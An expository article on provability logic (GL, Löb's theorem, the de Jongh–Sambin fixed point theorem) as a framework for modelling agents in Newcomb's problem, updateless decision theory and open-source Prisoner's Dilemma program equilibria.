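# Provability logic as a framework for agents that reason about their environment and each other

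## The decision problems behind the framework, and the logic it uses

Provability logic is a modal logic, meaning that it adds an operator such as "necessarily" to ordinary propositional logic. Its operator, written □, means "it is provable that", where the proofs are in a fixed formal theory of arithmetic. Logicians worked out its main results in the 1970s to study what mathematical theories can prove about their own proofs. Since 2013 a group of researchers, many of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, has used it to model agents that decide what to do by proving theorems about their environment and each other.

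An agent here is a computer program, or an arithmetic formula that represents one. Its environment may contain a predictor that has a copy of the agent's code, or a rival program that can read that code. Reasoning about such an environment is circular, because the environment's behavior depends on the agent's choice, which depends on what the agent can prove about the environment. Provability logic gives exact answers to many such circular questions. These questions came from decision theory, where the standard accounts of rational choice disagree about a few simple cases.

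### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. A player gets more by defecting whatever the opponent does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only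 pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation.

Now suppose the opponent is an exact copy of the player, both are deterministic, and both know this. The copies must act alike, so either both cooperate or both defect. Is it still rational to defect?

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. The copy's move is not an effect of the player's move, so a causal reasoner treats the probability p that the copy cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the causal reasoner defects whatever the value of p. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome an agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. The copy makes the same move as the player, so the payoff is 2 given that the player cooperates and 1 given that the player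 defects, and the evidential reasoner therefore cooperates.

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the most famous case of this conflict in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

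| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the second row is better by $1,000. The contents of the boxes are settled, so the causal reasoner takes both. The evidential reasoner takes one, because people who take one box nearly always find it full. The predictor does not have to be nearly perfect for the evidential reasoner to choose this way. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that the probability of a two-box forecast for those who take both boxes must exceed the probability for those who take one by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Here that ratio is 0.001, so a predictor that is equally accurate about both kinds of agent needs to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. The philosopher David Lewis pointed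 out in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy has the same structure, with the copy's move in place of the forecast.

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, that the situation rewards irrationality, and that an act can be irrational even if the people disposed to it prosper. They can add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake once the boxes are filled. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* makes the same point with a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The agent can see what is in them, so taking both is certain to yield $1,000 more than taking one, although nearly everyone who takes one leaves with a million.

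The two camps are largely answering different questions: which act is best in the agent's circumstances, and which way of choosing is best to have when others can foresee it. There is much less dispute about the second question. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) takes it as given that one-boxing is the best policy judged in advance, and that causal decision theory's advice is suboptimal by that standard. Someone who writes a program that others will read is choosing a policy in advance, so Soares and Fallenstein argue that a programmer whose agent will play against a copy of itself should not make it a causal reasoner.

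### The updateless proposal

This does not mean that the programmer should make the agent an evidential reasoner. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that trades shares and assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then writes to ask for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The letter explains all this. On receiving it, an evidential agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying has no influence on the scandal. Such an agent gets the letter whenever there is no scandal,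 so its expected loss is about $100 million. An agent that always refuses loses $150 million in 0.4 per cent of cases, or $0.6 million on average.

Evidential reasoning has a more basic difficulty when the agent is a program. A deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of itself assigns probability zero to every action it won't take. Probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined, so evidential reasoning cannot compare the action the agent will take with the alternatives. A similar problem arises, in a different form, when proofs replace probabilities.

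Causal agents are vulnerable to a simpler kind of blackmail. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if sure that the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than not paying, so a causal agent pays. The researcher can foresee this and releases the virus, but would not release it if the agent were one that would refuse to pay.

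Two changes to the causal theory deal with these cases. The first is to choose a policy, meaning a complete mapping from observations to actions, instead of choosing an action after the observation. An agent that compares "always pay" with "never pay" before taking account of the virus will settle on never paying, and will stick to it when the virus appears. But this is not enough if the researcher works from a copy of the agent's original code obtained earlier. Nothing the agent does now can causally affect what that copy would do, so a causal comparison of policies leaves it out. The second change is therefore that the agent should treat its choice as settling the output of its decision algorithm wherever anything runs or predicts that algorithm, so that if the agent refuses to pay, the researcher's copy refuses too.

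A theory with both features is called updateless decision theory, because the agent chooses its policy without first updating on its observations. It originated in Dai's (2009) *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dai pictured the agent as a program S that receives an input X, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is another program, P, which calls S in one or more places. To compare two outputs, the agent works out how P would run if S returned each of them on input X. A copy of S running inside a predictor therefore counts as much as the one controlling the agent's own body.

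Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, illustrates the point about updating. The agent starts with $100, and a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for its $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An agent that has already seen heads, and updates on it, sees only a request to give away $100. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, both causal and evidential agents refuse at that stage, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

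Dai's original version chose the best output for each input separately. A revision in 2010 had the agent choose the whole mapping at once, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote it as a formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the agent's estimate of how likely that history is if it implements f. It finds the mapping with the highest score and then, on receiving input X, returns whatever that mapping assigns to X.

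Nearly all the difficulty is in M, which Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine" while leaving open how it should work. The agent will implement only one mapping, and it is unclear what it means to ask how a deterministic world would have run if a deterministic part of it had behaved differently. Soares and Fallenstein discuss making the question precise by having the agent search for formal proofs of statements such as "if the agent adopts this policy, this outcome occurs".

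### Programs that read each other's source code

Assuming a perfect predictor is less odd among programs than among people, because one program can read another. In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore considered games in which players are computing machines that exchange descriptions of themselves before they play, though he held that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma remained irrational. Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation version 2* defines the game for programs. One player writes a program A and the other writes a program B, each of which takes the source code of another program as input and returns C or D. The moves are A(B) and B(A), where A(B) is the output of A when it reads B, and the payoffs are those of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

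The players now choose programs instead of moves, and this changes which outcomes are stable. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect still form such a pair. But *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which introduced the term, observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with other files. A player can therefore submit the program "cooperate if the opponent's source code is identical to mine, and otherwise defect". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which brought provability logic into the subject, calls this program CliqueBot. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had already described programs that do the same.

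Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the deviating player gets at most 1. So the pair is an equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium in this game when players choose moves directly. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

The program has to compare its input with its own text, which it can obtain by quining. Programmers write the program in two parts, a set of instructions and a quotation of those instructions, and the instructions rebuild the complete text from the quotation. The program therefore doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself. Every general-purpose programming language allows quining.

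CliqueBot's weakness is that it checks the other program's wording and ignores its behaviour. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that it defects against a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently or written in another programming language. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it, and CliqueBot would still defect against any trustworthy program missing from the list. A better agent would work out for itself how its opponent will act.

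The obvious way for an agent to choose its move is to simulate the other program on the agent's own source code and copy that program's move. This works well against a program that always cooperates or always defects, but it fails against another simulator. To find A(B), program A runs B on A, which makes B run A on B, which starts another run of B on A. No run ever returns a value, so neither program makes a move.

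Randomization can end the regress. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes the ε-grounded Fair Bot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these agents meet, each layer of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain has an average length of 1/ε and ends with probability 1. The last layer cooperates, and every layer above copies it. The drawback is that the agent also cooperates with a pure defector with probability ε. The method is harder to extend to more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that with three players each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the simulations multiply whenever ε is below 1/2.

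Barasz and colleagues also mention looking for a combination of moves that is consistent with both programs' rules, taking each rule as a condition on what the other program does. But there may be several such combinations or none, and then the method gives no answer.

An agent can instead try to prove what a program does without running it. Take a program that computes the trillionth digit of π and cooperates whether the digit is even or odd. A reader can prove in a few lines, without computing any digits, that it cooperates. Proof can also establish whatever a finished simulation can, since, as Duclaux and colleagues remark, such a simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. It is less obvious whether proof also escapes the regress. If two agents each cooperate exactly when they find a proof that the other cooperates, as Barasz and colleagues' FairBot does, each seems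 to need a proof about the other's proofs before it can begin. Settling the question requires knowing what a formal theory can prove about what it proves.

### Arithmetic as a language for programs and proofs

The framework uses Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms describe zero, the operation of adding one, addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. PA's formulas are about natural numbers, but a technique Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931 allows them to express claims about proofs as well. The technique assigns a code number, now known as a Gödel number, to every formula and every finite sequence of formulas. Because checking whether a sequence is a correct proof is mechanical, PA can express "p is the code of a correct proof of the formula with code x" as a relation between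 numbers. The sentence "there is a number p that codes a proof of φ" is then an ordinary statement of arithmetic, abbreviated □φ.

The same coding covers programs. A halting run is a finite sequence of steps, which can be coded as a number, so "program A returns C when given B" can also be written as a sentence of arithmetic. If A does halt and return C when given B, then PA proves the sentence, because the record of the run supplies the proof.

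□φ is distinct from the claim PA ⊢ φ, which means that a proof of φ in PA exists. Levine describes the difference as one between inside and outside. □φ is a sentence of PA and can appear as a premise or conclusion in PA's proofs, while PA ⊢ φ is a claim we make about PA. An agent's code refers to provability, so any theorem about such an agent has boxes in it.

Arithmetic has its own version of quining, the diagonal lemma. For any formula C(x) with one free variable there is a sentence B such that

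PA ⊢ B ↔ C(⌜B⌝),

where ⌜B⌝ is the Gödel number of B. Informally, B amounts to "I have property C". Gödel applied the lemma to "is not provable" and obtained a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. For agents the lemma does the work that quining does for programs. Barasz and colleagues treat an agent as a formula with one free variable, into which they insert the Gödel number of the opponent. The agent cooperates if the resulting sentence is true and defects if it is false. By the diagonal lemma such a formula can refer to its own Gödel number, and so there is a formula that implements CliqueBot.

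An agent that acts on proofs must also be able to act when no proof exists. A program can list all the proofs of PA and stop when it reaches a proof of φ, but if there isn't one, it runs for ever, and an agent that waits for it never acts. One idealisation that avoids this is to give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this. The agent can ask the oracle whether the search for a proof of φ would halt, so it can always follow the instruction "if φ is provable do this, otherwise do that". Slepnev, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gave an agent such an oracle and used it only to find out what a formal theory proves. Soares and Fallenstein think the idealisation is forgivable, since the aim is to define what it is to choose the best policy and not to supply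 a practical algorithm. Versions of the main theorems also exist for agents that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, and Barasz and colleagues rely on this when they ignore proof length and work with provability itself.

### Löb's theorem

For some sentences φ, PA does not prove that if φ is provable in PA then φ, even though everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true. The central fact of provability logic is exactly which of these implications PA proves.

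The logician Leon Henkin came to it in 1952 through a different question. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is true and unprovable. Henkin asked whether a sentence B that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ B ↔ □B, is provable. The equivalence seems to leave open whether B is provable and true or unprovable and false. Martin Löb answered the question three years later by proving a more general result.

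**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

So PA proves "if A is provable then A" only in the trivial case where it already proves A. Henkin's sentence satisfies the condition by definition, so it is provable and therefore true. Agents that wait for proofs of each other's cooperation are in much the same position, which is why the theorem matters so much for them. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes an introduction by Patrick LaVictoire that uses the theorem to illustrate the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

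The proof uses three properties of provability in PA, which now bear Löb's name:

- (L1) If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. When a proof exists, PA can verify that it does.
- (L2) PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). PA proves that one can chain proofs together.
- (L3) PA ⊢ □A → □□A. PA proves that (L1) holds.

Suppose that PA ⊢ □A → A. The following steps, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, lead to a proof of A.

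1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B with PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A). Informally, B amounts to "if I am provable, then A".
2. PA proves the left-to-right half of step 1. By (L1) it proves that this half is provable, and by (L2) it follows that PA ⊢ □B → □(□B → A).
3. By (L2) again, PA ⊢ □(□B → A) → (□□B → □A). Together with step 2 this gives PA ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A).
4. By (L3), PA ⊢ □B → □□B. So the extra condition in step 3 is met whenever □B holds, and PA ⊢ □B → □A.
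5. The supposition was that PA ⊢ □A → A. Hence PA ⊢ □B → A.
6. But □B → A is exactly what B is equivalent to in step 1. Hence PA ⊢ B.
7. By (L1), PA ⊢ □B.
8. From steps 5 and 7, PA ⊢ A.

Only step 5 uses the supposition. The earlier steps show in PA that if B is provable, then so is A. The supposition lets PA infer A from "A is provable", which is enough to prove B and then A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA, and it is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, because denying a sentence amounts to asserting that it implies a contradiction. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem, with ⊥ in place of A, it would also prove ⊥. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

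Löb also showed that PA can carry out this reasoning about itself. For every sentence A,

PA ⊢ □(□A → A) → □A.

### The logic GL

These facts about □ do not depend on what the sentences A and B happen to be about, and that suggests studying them on their own, in a logic that has no numbers in it. Logicians call this logic GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of propositional variables p, q and so on, the contradiction ⊥, the usual connectives and the box. Its axioms are

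- all formulas with the form of a propositional tautology,
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution axiom, and
- □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom.

The logic has two inference rules. One may infer B from A and A → B, and one may infer □A from A if A is a theorem, but not if A is only an assumption.

The list omits the principle □A → □□A, (L3) above, because it can be derived from the others. Let B be A ∧ □A. Then A implies □B → B, because □B implies □A, which together with A gives B. By the rule for theorems and the distribution axiom, □A implies □(□B → B). Löb's axiom then gives □B, which implies □□A.

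GL also lacks the principle □A → A, which logics of knowledge usually include because what one knows is true. Adding it would make GL inconsistent. The instance □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem, and so would □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom would then yield □⊥, from which ⊥ would follow by the original instance. Readers therefore cannot treat □ as knowledge or belief here, and agents in this framework cannot assume in a proof that whatever PA proves is true.

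To compare GL with PA one replaces each variable with a sentence of arithmetic and reads each box as provability in PA. Such a replacement is called a realisation. GL is sound for PA: if GL proves a formula, then PA proves every realisation of it. This is easy to check, because the axioms and rules match the facts of the previous pages one by one. The converse is hard. Robert Solovay proved it in 1976, and together the two directions give

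GL ⊢ A if and only if PA proves every realisation of A.

So GL includes everything that PA can prove, in this vocabulary, about its own provability. If GL does not prove a formula, Solovay's method constructs sentences of arithmetic that, when substituted for the formula's variables, produce a sentence PA does not prove. For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so there is a sentence φ for which PA cannot prove □φ ∨ □¬φ. If PA proved φ, it would also prove □φ, and therefore the disjunction. The same argument applies to ¬φ, so PA neither proves nor refutes φ.

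The result is useful because an algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula, while no algorithm can do the same for PA and an arbitrary sentence. This problem is in the complexity class PSPACE, which means that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. So when two agents can be described entirely in terms of what is provable about them, a computer can answer questions about their behaviour by working in GL instead of PA. GL can also handle self-reference, since Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved in 1975 that a formula defined in terms of its own provability always has an equivalent that does not mention itself. For example, Gödel's "I am not provable" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA.

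De Jongh and others showed in 1991 that GL is sound and complete not just for PA but for every theory that contains a certain weak fragment of arithmetic and proves no false statements of a simple existential form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this generality as both a strength and a weakness, the weakness being that GL does not distinguish between these theories. For the study of agents it is mostly a strength, because results that rest on GL alone still hold if the agents use another of these theories instead of PA.

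### Stronger theories: PA+n

An agent sometimes needs to know that a search for a proof will fail, and PA is poorly suited to showing this. DefectBot, for example, is a program that defects whatever its input, and PA proves that it defects. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA would be inconsistent. Conversely, if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. The statement "There is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates" is therefore equivalent, within PA, to the consistency of PA, so PA cannot prove it.

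The remedy is to add what is missing as an axiom. PA+1 is PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent, ¬□⊥. It proves at once that there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. By Gödel's theorem PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can repeat the step. In general PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) has the axioms of PA+n and the further axiom that PA+n is consistent. In the notation of GL the axiom that takes one from PA+(n−1) to PA+n is

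¬□…□⊥, with n boxes.

The axiom of PA+2 has a second box because PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes the axiom ¬□⊥. This means that PA proves □⊥, which is written □□⊥. Each theory in the sequence is stronger than the one before, and all of them are true of the natural numbers, given that PA is.

GL can express provability in these theories without a new operator. PA+1 proves φ exactly when PA proves that φ follows from the additional axiom, so "φ is provable in PA+1" becomes □(¬□⊥ → φ), and the same translation works for every PA+n. An agent can therefore use a stronger theory for one question about its opponent and plain PA for another, and still be described by a formula of GL. Barasz and colleagues call the distinction between what PA and PA+1 prove about DefectBot essential. Any agent that cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates will find no such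 proof against DefectBot, so it will defect. PA+1 proves that it defects, but PA does not.

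## Writing an agent and its environment as modal formulas

Using GL to answer a question about an agent requires first writing the agent and its environment as formulas. Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to do this. It starts with a program for the agent and another for its environment, and ends with a single condition in GL whose solution is the agent's action.

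### From programs to formulas

In the tutorial's example, the agent chooses between actions 1 and 2. The environment is a program U that takes no input, runs the agent's program A, and returns 10 if A returned 1 and 5 otherwise. The agent prefers 10. To choose, it uses a halting oracle to check what Peano arithmetic (PA) proves.

1. If PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10", return 1.
2. If PA proves "if A() = 2, then U() = 10", return 2.
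3. Otherwise, return 2.

The agent's code can refer to A and U by quining. The sentences in quotation marks must also be sentences of arithmetic. This is possible even for programs that consult an oracle, because there is an arithmetical formula Run(m, n) that is true exactly when the program with Gödel number m halts and returns n. "A() = 1" abbreviates an instance of this formula.

The next step is to read off from each program an equivalence that PA can prove. Let a stand for "A() = 1" and u for "U() = 10". The environment returns 10 exactly when the agent returns 1, so

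u ↔ a.

The agent returns 1 exactly when its first search succeeds, so

a ↔ □(a → u).

The agent's second search drops out, because the agent returns 2 whether or not that search succeeds. Both equivalences follow from the wording of the programs, and neither requires knowing what the agent will do. Substituting the first into the second gives

a ↔ □(a → a).

The sentence a → a is a tautology. PA proves it and also proves that it is provable in PA, so the right-hand side is equivalent to ⊤, the symbol for a trivially true sentence. Therefore a is true, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

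The last step is usually harder, because the right-hand side is a more complicated formula containing a. One looks for a closed formula (one without variables) that satisfies the same condition, then concludes that PA proves it equivalent to "A() = 1". That conclusion needs a theorem, because a condition might in principle have several solutions, and the agent's behaviour might correspond to a different one.

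It matters that PA proves the two equivalences, not just that they are true. PA is consistent, so ¬□⊥ and ⊤ are both true and in that sense equivalent. But □⊤ is true, while □¬□⊥ is false by Gödel's second theorem. So replacing a formula inside a box with another of the same truth value can turn a true statement into a false one. When GL proves two formulas equivalent, one can replace the other anywhere, as *A primer on provability logic* explains.

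Newcomb's problem can be written in the same way. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev wrote it as a program that runs the agent once to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and again to see which boxes the agent takes. Let a now mean that the agent takes only the opaque box. The agent gets $1,000,000 exactly when a is true and $1,000 exactly when it is false. The other two payoffs in the usual table, $1,001,000 and $0, would require two runs of the same deterministic program to give different results, so the formula for each is a ∧ ¬a, which is equivalent to ⊥. This is the environment of the previous example with larger sums of money, and an agent with the same design takes one box.

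### Why the agent's formula keeps its variables inside boxes

In u ↔ a, the variable a is outside any box because the environment runs the agent. On the right side of a ↔ □(a → u), both variables are inside a box because the agent's action depends only on what PA proves about the agent and its environment. The agent A cannot run the environment U, because U runs A, and this would start the same regress as when two players simulate each other.

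An environment may also use proofs. If a predictor fills the box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box, the environment's formula has □a where the formula for Slepnev's program has a. The agent's action may therefore appear inside or outside the scope of a □ in the environment's formula, but every variable in the agent's formula has to be inside one.

A formula is modalized in p if every occurrence of p lies inside a box, and fully modalized if this holds for all its variables. Boolos (1994), in *The fixed point theorem*, equivalently describes a formula modalized in p as a propositional combination of boxed formulas and variables other than p. For example, □(p → q) is fully modalized, while q ∧ ¬□p is modalized in p but not in q.

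The tutorial's environment also shows what happens without this restriction. Suppose a contrary agent could run U and took action 1 exactly when U returned 5. Its condition would be a ↔ ¬u. Since u ↔ a, this becomes a ↔ ¬a, which no sentence satisfies. An agreeable agent that took action 1 exactly when U returned 10 would have the condition a ↔ a. Every sentence satisfies that, so the condition does not determine what the agent does. Both agents' programs would run forever.

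If the agents instead look for proofs that they will get 10, the contrary agent takes action 1 unless it finds such a proof, and the agreeable agent takes action 1 only if it finds one. Their conditions are a ↔ ¬□a and a ↔ □a, which the Gödel and Henkin sentences satisfy respectively.

| Condition | Sentences that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬p | none |
| p ↔ p | all |
| p ↔ ¬□p | only those that PA proves equivalent to ¬□⊥ |
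| p ↔ □p | only those that PA proves equivalent to ⊤ |

Both agents take action 1, since ¬□⊥ and ⊤ are both true. PA proves this about the agreeable agent but not about the contrary one, which takes action 1 because there is no such proof.

### The fixed point theorem

The last two rows of the table are instances of de Jongh and Sambin's theorem.

**Fixed point theorem.** Let F(p) be a formula of GL that is modalized in p. It may contain other variables, inside or outside boxes. Then there is a formula H, without p and with no variables that are not already in F, such that

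GL ⊢ H ↔ F(H).

If I is another such formula, then GL ⊢ H ↔ I.

H is called a fixed point of F. Boolos's version is slightly stronger. Write ⊡φ for φ ∧ □φ, "φ is true and provable". Then

GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ F(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H).

So a self-referential condition on p is interchangeable with an explicit definition of p, as long as we assume the condition is provable as well as true. Uniqueness follows from this version. If H and I are both fixed points in Boolos's sense, then GL proves that ⊡(p ↔ H) and ⊡(p ↔ I) are equivalent. Substituting H for p turns the first into the trivial ⊡(H ↔ H), so GL proves the second, ⊡(H ↔ I).

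The requirement that p be inside boxes is easiest to understand in the possible-worlds interpretation of GL. A model consists of worlds, some of which are accessible from others, and □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. Accessibility is transitive, and there are no infinite chains in which each world is accessible from the previous one. GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such model.

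As van Benthem explains in *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic*, if a formula is modalized in p, its truth value at a world depends on p only at the worlds that world sees. One can therefore solve p ↔ F(p) step by step when F(p) is modalized in p. At a world that sees no worlds, every boxed formula is true, which settles F(p) and hence p. One then moves to worlds that see only worlds where p is already settled, and so on. Van Benthem compares this to definition by recursion in set theory. The solution is unique. If two solutions differed, they would differ at some world while agreeing at every world it sees. But then F would have the same value for both at that world, so they would agree there too. The procedure cannot begin for p ↔ ¬p, since the value of p at each world depends on its value at that same world.

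This argument shows where p has to be true, but not that a formula of GL describes those worlds. De Jongh found a simple argument for the case where F(p) is a single boxed formula □D(p). Replacing p with ⊤ gives the fixed point, H = □D(⊤). If H is true at a world w, then by transitivity it is true at every world w sees. H has the same value as ⊤ at all those worlds, so □D(H) is also true at w. If H is false at w, then there is a world v, either w itself or a world w sees, where H is false but H is true at every world v sees. At v, □D(H) therefore has the same value as □D(⊤), which is false there. □D(H) must then be false at w as well, because a boxed formula that is true at w is true at every world w sees. So H and □D(H) have the same value at every world.

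Formulas with several boxed parts take longer. For each boxed part, one replaces it with ⊤ and finds the fixed point of the resulting simpler formula. One then substitutes each fixed point for p inside the corresponding box of the original formula. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* applies this to p ↔ ¬□(q → p). Replacing the box with ⊤ gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥. Substituting ⊥ for p inside the original box gives ¬□(q → ⊥), which simplifies to ¬□¬q.

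De Jongh's rule also simplifies the tutorial's agent. In a ↔ □(a → u), treat u as a fixed parameter. Replacing a by ⊤ inside the box gives □(⊤ → u), which is equivalent to □u. An agent that takes action 1 exactly when PA proves that action 1 leads to 10 therefore behaves like one that takes action 1 exactly when PA proves that the agent will get 10. The two rules are equivalent by Löb's axiom, □(□u → u) → □u, although the second sounds like wishful thinking because the statement PA must prove does not mention the action.

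Being modalized is sufficient but not necessary for a unique fixed point. For example, p occurs outside any box in the condition p ↔ (p ∨ ⊤), but the only solution is still ⊤. Arbital describes finding a necessary condition as an open problem.

### Why the agent's action is well defined

The theorem is about formulas of GL, while "A() = 1" is a long sentence of arithmetic about a particular program. To connect them, Barasz and colleagues prove a corollary. Suppose F is modalized in p, and ψ and ψ′ are two sentences of arithmetic such that

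PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(ψ) and PA ⊢ ψ′ ↔ F(ψ′).

Then PA ⊢ ψ ↔ ψ′. GL proves that any two solutions are equivalent if both conditions hold and are provable. Since GL is sound for PA, PA proves the same about ψ and ψ′. Assuming that the conditions are provable adds no further requirement, because whenever PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable.

Now let ψ be "A() = 1" and let ψ′ be the closed formula that solves the agent's condition, read as a sentence of arithmetic. Inspecting the programs shows that ψ satisfies the condition, and a calculation in GL shows that ψ′ does too, so by the corollary PA proves them equivalent. The agent therefore returns 1 exactly when ψ′ is true of the natural numbers, which can be checked by evaluating the closed formula along a chain of possible worlds.

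Source code details that do not affect the condition do not affect the result. If two programmers write the agent in different languages, and PA proves the same equivalence about both programs, PA also proves that both take the same action. CliqueBot, by contrast, treats the two programs differently.

### Several actions and outcomes

One variable is enough to describe a choice between two actions. For m actions, an agent is a list of closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i. For n outcomes, the environment is a list of closed formulas U₁, …, Uₙ, ordered from the best outcome to the worst. If the agent likes several outcomes equally, they share a formula. For example, if the second, fifth and seventh possible events are equally good and better than any other, then U₁ is the disjunction of their formulas.

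GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. For a list of three this means that GL proves

(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₃) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₃) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ ∧ φ₃).

Without this requirement an agent might take two actions at once, or none.

These lists describe a particular agent in a particular environment. To compare how different agents do in the same environment, or how one agent does in different environments, we leave slots in the formulas.

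- A modal decision problem is a list P₁(a₁, …, aₘ), …, Pₙ(a₁, …, aₘ), with slots for the agent's actions. The slots may be inside or outside boxes.
- A modal decision theory is a list T₁(u₁, …, uₙ), …, Tₘ(u₁, …, uₙ) of fully modalized formulas, with slots for the outcomes.

Here too GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true, whatever goes into the slots. Fallenstein proposed a similar pair of definitions in a comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, a 2014 post by Slepnev under the name cousin_it. (The forum that now hosts the post shows a 2017 date.) In Fallenstein's version, the decision theory's formulas also had slots for the agent's own actions, inside boxes. The fixed point theorem makes those slots unnecessary, just as it reduced □(a → u) to □u.

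In this notation, the tutorial's decision problem is P₁ = a₁ and P₂ = ¬a₁. P₂ cannot be a₂, because substituting false formulas for both a₁ and a₂ would mean that neither outcome occurs. The agent's decision theory is T₁ = □u₁ and T₂ = ¬□u₁.

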